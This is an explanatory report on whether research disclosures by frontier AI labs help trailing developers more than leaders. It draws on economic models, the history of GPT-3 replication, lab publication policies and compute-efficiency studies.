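# Whether published research from frontier AI labs helps trailing developers more than leaders

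## What labs disclose and what it means to help one developer more

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The findings are therefore expensive, but labs still make some of them public in research papers, blog posts, conference talks and system cards (documents on capability and safety released with a new model). Sharing a finding in any of these ways is a disclosure.

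A competitor that reads a lab's disclosure can use the result without paying for the research behind it. Economists call this benefit a knowledge spillover. People who study AI disagree about which developers gain the most from it. It may be those that are behind, since they have the most left to learn, or those already close to the front, since they have the chips and staff to put a new idea to work quickly.

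### What a lab can disclose

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Insights range from ideas that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation to ones that need tens of thousands of lines of code. A lab can also reveal more or less of an insight, and which part of the search for it readers can skip depends on how much the lab reveals.

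The least a lab can disclose is a research direction, meaning that a line of work is under way or has succeeded, without the full method. A lab can disclose this just by selling a product. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Other labs learned from its release that the approach worked, and several had reasoning models within months, as Epoch AI recounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

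A full method describes the architecture, the training procedure, the settings and sometimes the code in enough detail for a competent team to rebuild the result. Rebuilding still takes time, and Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run even for a lab that knows exactly what to do from the first day.

A negative result is a finding that an approach failed under stated conditions. For example, a lab might report that a method of filtering training text stopped helping once its models passed a certain size. Developers with models that large can rule out the method, but those with smaller models learn less and may even drop a method that would have worked for them.

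A field map is a survey of where results have been found or are likely to be found. The standard example is scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and compute (processing power) increase. A developer can use one to divide up a budget before spending it. Roadmaps serve the same purpose less precisely.

The last kind of disclosure is the measured progress figure, a single number for how far or how fast capability has moved. For example, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, reports that AI capability doubles every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. Nobody can build anything from such a number, but it may well change how much a rival invests. A series of these figures over time forms a progress curve, which can serve as a field map.

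### Other routes to the same knowledge

Rivals also learn in ways that no publication policy controls:

- **Staff moves.** Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic.
- **Distillation,** which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. (Epoch AI points out that the word originally meant something narrower: training a small model on a larger one's full set of output probabilities.)
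- **Leaks,** through gossip, careless talk at parties or a conference presentation that goes a little too far.
- **Theft,** by hacking, bribery, planted job candidates and much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, and the experts they consulted worried most about the ones that work through people.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires. Hiring also doesn't always carry knowledge from strong labs to weak ones. Shazeer and Jumper both moved from one leading lab to another, and Epoch AI notes that researchers leave labs with little compute for labs with more, as well as the reverse.

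Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in 130 lines of business to rate seven ways of learning about a rival's new technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Publications and technical meetings averaged 4.07. Hiring away the rival's researchers scored about the same, at 4.02 for new processes and 4.08 for new products, and doing one's own research scored highest, at 4.76 and 5.00. These scores may not carry over to AI, because they are decades old and come from industries such as food processing, metals and chemicals. But executives who rated publications highly also tended to rate hiring and informal conversation highly. If that pattern holds in AI, a lab that withholds a paper only slows its rivals a little, because they can learn the same thing in other ways.

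### Leader and lead

The leader is the developer that already has a given result. A small company can be the leader on one technique even if its models are far behind overall. A trailing developer lacks the result and has less compute or weaker models than the leader. The lead is the time a trailing developer needs to match what the leader can do today.

That last definition has to be precise, because "six months ahead" can mean two quite different things. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). The lead as defined above is the catch-up time. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's speed is

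*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of that gap that diffusion of the leader's knowledge closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so there is less to borrow and the follower slows down as it approaches. It draws level after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to own progress at the moment of the halt.

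Catch-up time therefore exceeds calendar lag for any follower that borrows knowledge and had been keeping pace before the halt. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. If the lag is four months instead, the share is 94 percent, and if it is eight months, the share is 58 percent. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, so the 80 percent figure is not a measurement of any real lab. It also covers every way knowledge spreads, and papers are only one of them.

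### Does one disclosure narrow the discloser's lead?

Arguments about publication often conflate three questions: whether a single disclosure narrows the disclosing lab's lead, which recipients gain most from it, and who gains if every lab discloses. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them.

Suppose a leader publishes a new training method. A distant developer would need 12 months to find the method on its own but can rebuild it from the paper in 4. A close rival would need 3 months without the paper and 2 with it. Publication therefore cuts the leader's lead on this method by 8 months over the distant developer and by 1 month over the close rival.

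When a leading lab publishes a method, its lead shrinks or stays the same, almost by definition. The lab already has the method and learns nothing by publishing it, while readers may learn from the paper or ignore it. A reader could misunderstand the paper and waste a year, but no lab can count on that. A lab that publishes less to protect its lead needs to assume only that publishing can shrink that lead, and can stay neutral on who gains most.

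A leader can make up for the lead it loses by publishing if it gets something back. An outsider might find a mistake in the method, or improve it and publish the improvement. A good researcher might join the lab because it lets its staff publish. But these returns protect the lead only to the extent that the leader gains more from them than its rivals do, and the close rival can also read the outsider's improvement. In the example, the returns must put the leader one extra month ahead of the close rival and eight extra months ahead of the distant developer to make up for publishing. A gain of one month is easy to imagine, but eight months is a lot to expect from a single paper.

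### Which recipients gain most?

In the example, the distant developer saves 8 months and the close rival saves 1, but this result depends on the rebuilding times. The months saved are the time it would take to find the method without the paper minus the time it takes to rebuild it from the paper, and both tend to rise with distance from the front. If the distant developer had too few chips and engineers, and needed 11.5 months to get the published method working, it would save half a month, less than the close rival.

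The disagreement is about which of the two times grows faster as a developer falls further behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasize rebuilding time, arguing that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. (Someone without them could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer.) Economists call a firm's ability to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Gan's model makes diffusion proportional to the gap and does not account for the follower's chips or staff. That simplification is reasonable for a paper about treaties, but the model assumes that developers further behind borrow more, so it cannot serve as evidence that they do.

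Which developer benefits more can also depend on whether savings are counted in months or compute. In the original example, the distant developer saves 8 months and the close rival saves 1. If the distant developer uses 1 unit of compute a month on this work and the close rival uses 10, whether they are searching or rebuilding, the distant developer saves 8 units and the close rival saves 10, which reverses the ranking. A tenfold difference is realistic. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

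The distant developer again gains more if the saving is measured as a proportion, since it avoids two thirds of its bill and the close rival avoids one third. Epoch AI reasons in proportions. If a technique helps every lab equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold, so a lab with little compute gains ground only from techniques that help it more than they help other labs.

Profit is a messier measure. Suppose the method earns the distant developer $2 million a month and the close rival, which has far more customers, $40 million. Getting it eight months sooner is then worth $16 million to the distant developer, and getting it one month sooner is worth $40 million to the close rival. But the two may compete for the same customers, and the paper cuts the close rival's head start over the distant developer from nine months (month 3 to month 12) to two (month 2 to month 4). If the distant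 developer's arrival reduces the close rival's profit from the method to $30 million a month, the close rival earns $360 million over the first twelve months without the paper and $320 million with it. Publication then leaves the close rival $40 million worse off, even though it gets the method a month sooner.

| What is counted (all numbers invented) | Distant developer | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
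| Months saved | 8 | 1 |
| Compute saved | 8 units | 10 units |
| Share of the compute bill saved | two thirds | one third |
| Profit, if the two do not compete | +$16 million | +$40 million |
| Profit, if they do | +$16 million | −$40 million |

Which of these measures to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the leader to have time for safety work before others catch up would measure the lead in months. An investor in the close rival would look at profit, which a paper may reduce if the rival's other competitors can read it too.

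### What changes if every lab discloses?

No lab leads on every result, so adding up the effects of individual papers does not settle whether publishing helps trailing developers more. If all labs publish, each gives away some results and receives others. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of compute can also copy labs with little, especially when the smaller lab releases its models openly, and that big companies still follow the academic literature.

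Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large lab publishes ten useful results a year and a small lab publishes two, and that each result saves the other lab a month of work. The small lab saves ten months and the large lab saves two. But if the small lab uses 1 unit of compute a month and the large lab uses 10, the small lab saves 10 units and the large lab saves 20. The large lab saves twice as much compute, which it can use to find more results, even though it shared five times as many results as it received.

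Some evidence links general openness to faster progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares competitions in which entrants could see the best solutions so far with competitions that hid them for an initial phase. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting results as closed phases of the same length. The difference also appears between the two phases of a single competition. But a record can be a very small improvement, and faster progress at the frontier could come with either a wider or a narrower gap between entrants.

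A competition also has rules that force everyone to show their work and a prize that stays the same whether they do or not, while companies have neither. Levin and colleagues describe two opposing effects when rivals can easily learn from each other. Firms waste less effort on duplicate research, but each has less reason to fund research. Publishing a single paper hardly changes that incentive. A rule that every lab must publish could change how much research the labs do, and the ones that cut back most might be those whose discoveries the others had been using.

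## The view that disclosure mainly helps those behind

The simplest argument for this view is that a published method spares other developers the work of finding it, including the failed experiments. The lab that publishes it has already done that work. Developers far behind the frontier usually have most of it still to do, so the paper saves them the most.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued along these lines in March 2023, when the company released its GPT-4 model with almost no technical detail. He told The Verge that building it had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time and that "there are many many companies who want to do the same thing" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). Sutskever was defending one company's decision, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had made a more general argument six years earlier.

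### How openness narrows the gap

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Developers progress at different speeds partly because some have better algorithms. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in compute and data. Bostrom therefore expects openness to bring more developers close to the front and to make the final stage of a race to superintelligent AI tighter.

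His main worry is safety. In his example, a leader needs six more months to build and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its system works. A leader that is a year ahead can do this and still be first, but one that is only three months ahead has to skip some of the work or risk letting a less careful developer overtake it.

Bostrom also offers a small model of why secrecy favors large groups, though he calls it too simple to be realistic. An AI system requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years then finds all the ideas with probability

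*(1 − e^(−rny))^k*.

In an invented example, a lone researcher has a 9.5 percent chance of finding any one idea in the time available (*ry* = 0.1), and a group of ten has a 63 percent chance. If the system needs three ideas and nobody shares anything, the lone researcher has about a 0.09 percent chance of finding all three and the group has a 25 percent chance, so the group is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If someone publishes two of the ideas, everyone needs only the third. The lone researcher then has a 9.5 percent chance and the group has a 63 percent chance, so the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed.

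Publication therefore multiplies the loner's chances by about 110 and the group's by 2.5. But the group's chances rise by 38 percentage points, compared with 9 for the loner. Even in a model that seems to favor small developers, who benefits more depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

Bostrom's main argument also assumes that a developer that can read about an algorithm can use it. Elsewhere in the paper, he acknowledges that copying takes time and effort, which can give the originator a temporary effective monopoly. He considered computing power fairly widely distributed, and thought one company was more likely to get far ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's compute. If some labs have ten times as much compute as others, as Epoch AI's spending figures suggest, one developer could still be far ahead of another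 with identical algorithms.

Bostrom suggests that publishing results long before the final stage of a race may do little to make the race closer, because the information would have spread by then anyway. On this reasoning, a disclosure most helps the readers who would otherwise have waited longest for the result.

### How much a release adds

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for this. Suppose an actor would eventually get a capability without the developer's help, whether by inventing it, stealing it, distilling it or using a competitor's release. If it does so at a constant rate of *λ* per year, the probability that it has the capability by time *t* is 1 − *e^(−λt)*. An immediate release raises that probability to 1. The release therefore adds

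*q · e^(−λt)*

to the actor's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the capability is to that actor.

The average wait without a release is 1/*λ* years. A slow actor with *λ* = 0.5 would wait two years on average, and a fast one with *λ* = 2 would wait six months. Within one year, the slow actor would have a 39 percent chance of getting the capability on its own, and the fast one an 86 percent chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, the release adds 0.61*q* for the slow actor and 0.14*q* for the fast one.

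| Time since release | Added for the slow actor (*λ* = 0.5) | Added for the fast actor (*λ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.78*q* | 0.37*q* |
| 1 year | 0.61*q* | 0.14*q* |
| 2 years | 0.37*q* | 0.02*q* |
| 5 years | 0.08*q* | almost nothing |

The slow actor gains more at every date, although both gain less as time passes. If both can use the capability immediately, the release saves the slow actor two years on average and the fast actor six months.

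These results depend on the capability being equally useful to both actors. At one year, the fast actor gains more if the capability is over 4.5 times as useful to it as to the slow actor. In Commey's example with the same two rates, *q* is 5 for the fast actor and 1 for the slow one, and the release adds 0.68 for the fast actor and 0.61 for the slow one. A trailing developer can therefore gain more from a result than a close rival does, as long as it doesn't make much worse use of it.

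Commey's model covers the release of open weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run an AI system, and its actors are adversaries and defenders rather than competing labs. Applying it to research papers therefore extends it. Commey is concerned that sophisticated adversaries may be able to get a capability in ways that ordinary defenders can't, in which case withholding the weights delays defenders more than adversaries.

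Unlike users of released weights, readers of a paper still have to rebuild the result. Commey includes a version of the model with a delay between release and effective use, and the delay can change which actor benefits more. Suppose the slow actor needs 18 months to rebuild a published method and the fast one needs three. One year after publication, the paper has added nothing for the slow actor and 0.14*q* for the fast one. After two years, it has added 0.37*q* for the slow actor and 0.02*q* for the fast one. Whether publication helps the slow actor more can therefore depend on the time horizon.

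The constant rate is another simplification. It implies that a year of searching brings a developer no closer to the answer, whereas real projects usually make progress. A close rival that is one month from finishing would save only that month by reading the paper, but the formula counts its full average wait of six months and so overstates its gain.

The model also leaves out actors learning from each other. A well-equipped lab might reproduce a published method and release the result as an open model, which would help developers that could not have reproduced it themselves.

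### How GPT-3's published details spread

The history of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, provides a rough test. OpenAI published the model's architecture and hyperparameters (training settings, such as how much the model changes at each step) but kept the training code and weights private.

EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time contributors, set out to replicate GPT-3 and released a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. It based its hyperparameters on GPT-3's because testing many combinations on a model of that size would have cost too much. One analyst estimated in 2022 that this shortened the project by about two weeks, with a plausible range of zero to six. For a developer replicating GPT-3 at full size, having all the hyperparameters would save about 8 percent of the compute bill (with a range of 1 to 20 percent), or roughly $440,000.

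The same analyst also estimated how much time other developers might have saved if OpenAI had published its training code. EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner (range one to six months), while Meta, which released its own replication of GPT-3 in May 2022, might have saved two weeks (range one to six weeks). Meta had more staff with more experience, so it needed the code less. This supports the view that disclosure helps weaker developers more, at least in time saved.

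But these are guesses about something that never happened, and some of the difference is due to EleutherAI's volunteers working part-time. A task that takes a full-time engineer two weeks could easily take a volunteer two months. EleutherAI also had a smaller computing budget than Meta, and its model had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

Publishing GPT-3's details didn't make catching up fast. Meta needed about two years to match the model, and by then Google and DeepMind had built better ones. Some of the help also went from a smaller developer to a larger one, because Meta trained its replication on part of the Pile, a public training dataset that EleutherAI had created without funding.

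### What labs said when they published less

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method from its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," but that this would change as models became more capable. He also told Fortune that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly (Kahn, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, 2023).

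Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favor openness in its early years. He argued that artificial general intelligence would eventually be too powerful to open-source. This argument is about the danger of sharing a finished system, and it would apply even if sharing had no effect on who was ahead.

In early 2023, Google began letting its researchers publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to build the findings into its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. Google made the change partly out of concern that papers from Google Research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. It also sped up the process of turning research into products, so the policy didn't necessarily delay every paper for long.

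In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the lab was delaying papers on generative AI that it considered "strategic," so that rivals such as OpenAI could not benefit from its latest work. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers could not publish papers that gave away secrets about Gemini, Google's family of models. All three articles draw on the Financial Times report, so they do not independently confirm it.

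### What a lab's secrecy is evidence of

Restricting papers makes it harder for a lab to hire, so it is better evidence of what the lab believes than a statement alone. Bostrom points out that researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations. A lab that restricts papers anyway presumably expects to gain more than it loses in hiring, though protecting a research lead is only one possible gain.

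Labs may also withhold details to avoid lawsuits. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it probably under copyright, and a detailed description of the data could help someone sue. Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was one reason for OpenAI's silence. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Legal risk could well explain why a lab hides its data, but it doesn't explain well why a lab would hide a model's size or the number of chips used to train it.

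Labs may also withhold research to avoid embarrassment. DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper reporting that Gemini does badly on some test might drive away Google's customers without helping a rival's engineers build anything, so withholding it would protect Google's reputation but not a technical lead.

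Labs can withhold the same details for safety or competitive reasons, since a training recipe that helps a rival catch up may also help someone build a dangerous system. Commey notes that a lab that controls access to its model keeps its subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on it, whether or not the restriction improves security. The lab may sincerely believe in the safety benefits, but because it also profits, outsiders can't easily tell how much those benefits influenced its decision.

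Google's 2023 policy is the clearest sign of a competitive motive. A paper that is dangerous or legally risky usually remains so after the company launches a product, so holding papers back until Google has had a chance to use them makes most sense as a way to protect a head start. Sutskever's ranking of his reasons suggests the same motive at OpenAI, at least in 2023.

Even when a lab withholds a paper for purely competitive reasons, its decision does not show which readers it thinks would gain most. Google was worried about OpenAI, a well-funded company whose chatbot had just caught it off guard, rather than a small developer years behind. If such a rival would find a result on its own at a rate of *λ* = 2 per year, it has an 86 percent chance of getting it within a year whatever the lab publishes. Secrecy would probably delay the rival by only a few months, while a distant developer might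 lose years. The lab could know this and still withhold the paper, because a short delay to a direct competitor may be worth more to it than a long delay to a company that takes none of its business.

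## The view that disclosure helps leaders as much or more

A developer that reads about a method still has to get it working. If that takes experienced staff and a lot of compute, the labs that have the most of both may gain more from a paper than the labs furthest behind. In Commey's formula, the result's greater usefulness to a strong developer would then outweigh the longer time a weak one would have waited for it without the paper.

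"Leaders" here means the strongest developers overall, regardless of which one has a particular result. A lab already knows what is in its own paper, so the argument is about what strong labs gain from reading other people's papers and from publishing their own.

### Using a published result takes capacity

Economists traditionally thought of research as producing new information that rivals could use for free. Cohen and Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989) argued that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government labs. Their *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially.

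This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first language. Similarly, a team that has trained dozens of large models can probably tell which details of a paper matter, and whether a replication failed because of a bad idea or a bug. A less experienced team might give up on a good method.

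A weak developer can try to hire people with this experience, but Cohen and Levinthal doubt that this works quickly, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own systems and routines, which new technical staff take a long time to learn. They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. The firm stops noticing important developments and so sees little reason to invest, while the cost of catching up keeps rising.

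Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the idea to countries. In their model, a country's productivity *A* grows in each period by

*m(g − 1)A + k(F − A)*,

where *F* is productivity at the world frontier, *g* is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity, and *m* and *k* are the intensities of innovation and imitation. Gan's model of AI labs also makes borrowing proportional to the gap, but it holds the proportion constant. Aghion and Jaravel allow *k* to rise or fall as the gap widens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer 10 points behind can absorb 20 percent of the gap in a year, and one 40 points behind can absorb only 3 percent. The nearer developer then gains 2 points and the distant one gains 1.2, although the distant one has four times as much to learn.

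Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms, using data from the 1970s and the survey by Levin and colleagues. They reasoned that if firms need their own research to learn from others, they should do more of it when useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Basic science should be harder to absorb than applied science, because researchers don't tailor it to a firm's needs. Each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales for a basic science, and lower by 0.08 percent of sales for an applied one. Computer science was classed as an applied field, but its results were more like those of a basic one, possibly because it was advancing quickly. AI is also advancing quickly, which should make absorptive capacity more important in that field.

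The test is indirect because it measures what firms spent on research, not what they gained from a rival's disclosure. The theory also implies that a firm's own research helps it less in absorbing outside knowledge when that knowledge is explicit and easy to learn, and not at all when using it takes no expertise. Strong labs should therefore have the biggest advantage when a disclosure is vague, such as a hint in a conference talk, and a smaller one when a paper comes with working code. This fits the estimate that GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers more time than it would have saved Meta's engineers.

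### Compute multiplies ideas

Even if two developers understand a paper equally well, the one with more compute can do more with it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. The paper adapts both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which makes the same distinction for methods that need less data.

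The access effect can be very large. In 2017, training a model to classify images in the ImageNet dataset with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. But the developers that could afford the $1,000 model in 2017 also advanced. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor is the first to reach a new capability as efficiency improves. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual later still. By then the large investor has developed something better.

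The large investor stops pulling ahead if performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-funded lab has almost nothing left to gain. In other markets, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. A trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its competitors' may win most of the trades.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that every developer has equal access to improvements, then consider what happens when labs keep them secret. Large labs employ many of the best researchers and often discover new methods first, so secrecy widens their lead. The model therefore supports the claim that large labs can stay ahead when everyone publishes, but not the stronger claim that publishing their own methods puts them further ahead than secrecy would.

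Published methods widen the gap only if they help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that some methods do. It measured how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one, and whether that saving changes with the size of the training run. It mainly compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, a type of neural network that transformers largely replaced.

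The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level, which takes larger training runs. Extrapolating this trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage grows by about 63 percent each year as the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold. This implies that a developer with ten times as much compute gets a saving about 2.2 times as large.

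From 2012 to 2023, they estimate, better methods made training about 3,360 times as efficient for a developer at the 2023 compute frontier. For very small training runs, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with more compute the most.

These estimates rely on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while modern language models have billions. Small errors in the measured trend could change the result substantially, and an LSTM with better settings might have kept up with the transformer for longer.

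Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested showed little sign of favoring large developers. Together, these cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten, and the saving was about the same at every size tested. If that is typical, most papers about training methods leave the gap between large and small developers roughly unchanged, while a rare breakthrough like the transformer widens it.

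Researchers also disagree somewhat about how common such breakthroughs are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits statistical models to past results and finds that changes in how performance scales with size contributed little to overall progress. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect directly, though only in small models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large training runs, and illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals

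*min(A, T) · T*,

where *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *A* rises from 50 to 100. A developer with 100 units of compute goes from 5,000 to 10,000, and one with 10 units stays at 100. The small developer could read every paper and gain nothing until it had more compute.

The same work suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were looking for them as compute grew. If so, a developer with little compute might be able to find methods that suit its own budget. But frontier labs have little reason to look for those methods, so their papers would still be of limited help.

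### Publication and a tenfold compute gap

The effect of publication on the gap between labs depends on who already had the method. Suppose a large lab has 100 units of compute, a small lab has 10, and a new method lets each unit do the work of three. If an academic publishes the method and both labs adopt it, they have the equivalent of 300 and 30 units, and the ratio is still 10. If the method works better at larger scale, so that each of the large lab's units does the work of five, they have the equivalent of 500 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 17.

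If the large lab discovered the threefold saving and kept it secret, it would have the equivalent of 300 units against the small lab's 10, a ratio of 30. Publication would give the small lab the same saving and cut the ratio to 10.

| Who had the method before publication | Ratio if the saving is threefold for both | Ratio if it is fivefold for the large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | stays at 10 | rises from 10 to 17 |
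| Only the large lab | falls from 30 to 10 | falls from 50 to 17 |
| Only the small lab | rises from 3.3 to 10 | rises from 3.3 to 17 |

The view that disclosure favors leaders is most convincing for ideas that come from universities or trailing developers. When a small lab publishes its best method, it gives up an advantage that was offsetting its lack of compute. The view is least convincing for a leader's own secrets, because the leader already benefits from them. Even if a method works much better at large scale, publishing it either helps the small lab catch up or, if the small lab can't use it, leaves the gap the same.

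The example assumes that both labs adopt the method immediately. If the large lab takes a month to rebuild an academic's published method and the small lab takes a year, the ratio is 30 for the eleven months in between. Absorptive capacity can therefore give the large lab a temporary advantage even when the saving is the same for both.

### Can labs with a tenth of the compute keep up?

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI identified three ways a lab with little compute can use it more efficiently: inventing better methods, copying those of frontier labs, or training on the outputs of frontier models.

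Of these, only inventing better methods could put a small lab ahead. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate words to one another. A lab with small training runs can also take more risks, since a failed run costs less. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and frontier labs can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Google and OpenAI also developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that invention favors labs with more compute.

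Copying is the route that publication affects most directly. If copying let trailing labs skip most of the search, they should spend a smaller share of their compute on experiments and a larger share on the final training runs for models they release. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for this pattern in documents that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released when they went public in January 2026.

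| Lab | Compute spending on research and development | Share on final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

The remainder includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the labs never released. MiniMax's share for final runs is higher than OpenAI's, as one would expect if MiniMax were copying, but Zhipu's is only slightly higher. MiniMax's figure also depends on a very uncertain estimate for a video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

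Epoch AI's April essay treats these figures as a sign that copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. That seems right, but the figures don't show how much copying saved. MiniMax spent about a fortieth as much as OpenAI on everything except final runs. It may have needed less because it could see what had worked elsewhere, or it may have had less money and built weaker models. Cohen and Levinthal's theory also predicts that firms that copy will keep doing research, because they need it to copy well.

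Epoch AI doubts that copying favors small labs very much, because large labs copy small ones too. Frontier labs now publish less than they used to, so large labs may even have more to read from small labs than small labs have from them.

The third route, training on a stronger model's outputs, looks most promising for small labs. Epoch AI guesses that it could make their compute several times as efficient, though the evidence is patchy. One open model, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens (pieces of text), but only part of that reduction can have come from training on other models' outputs. The benefit also depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter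 model scored 33.8 percent.

Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule this out. The gap may not stay tenfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI had earlier put Anthropic's compute spending for all of 2025 at about $6.8 billion.

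But a disclosure can help trailing developers a lot without closing the gap. In the example above, publishing the large lab's secret cuts its advantage from thirtyfold to tenfold. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that disclosure mainly helps those behind. The most effective route Epoch AI identifies also doesn't depend on publication, since rivals can train on a lab's model outputs even if the lab publishes no papers.

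### What a lab gets back for publishing

*If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, lists several benefits a lab can get from publishing its work, including help with hiring. The essay claims that Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 partly because he felt its research lab was restricting publication, and that he then founded a competitor. If that is right, restricting publication can even create a rival.

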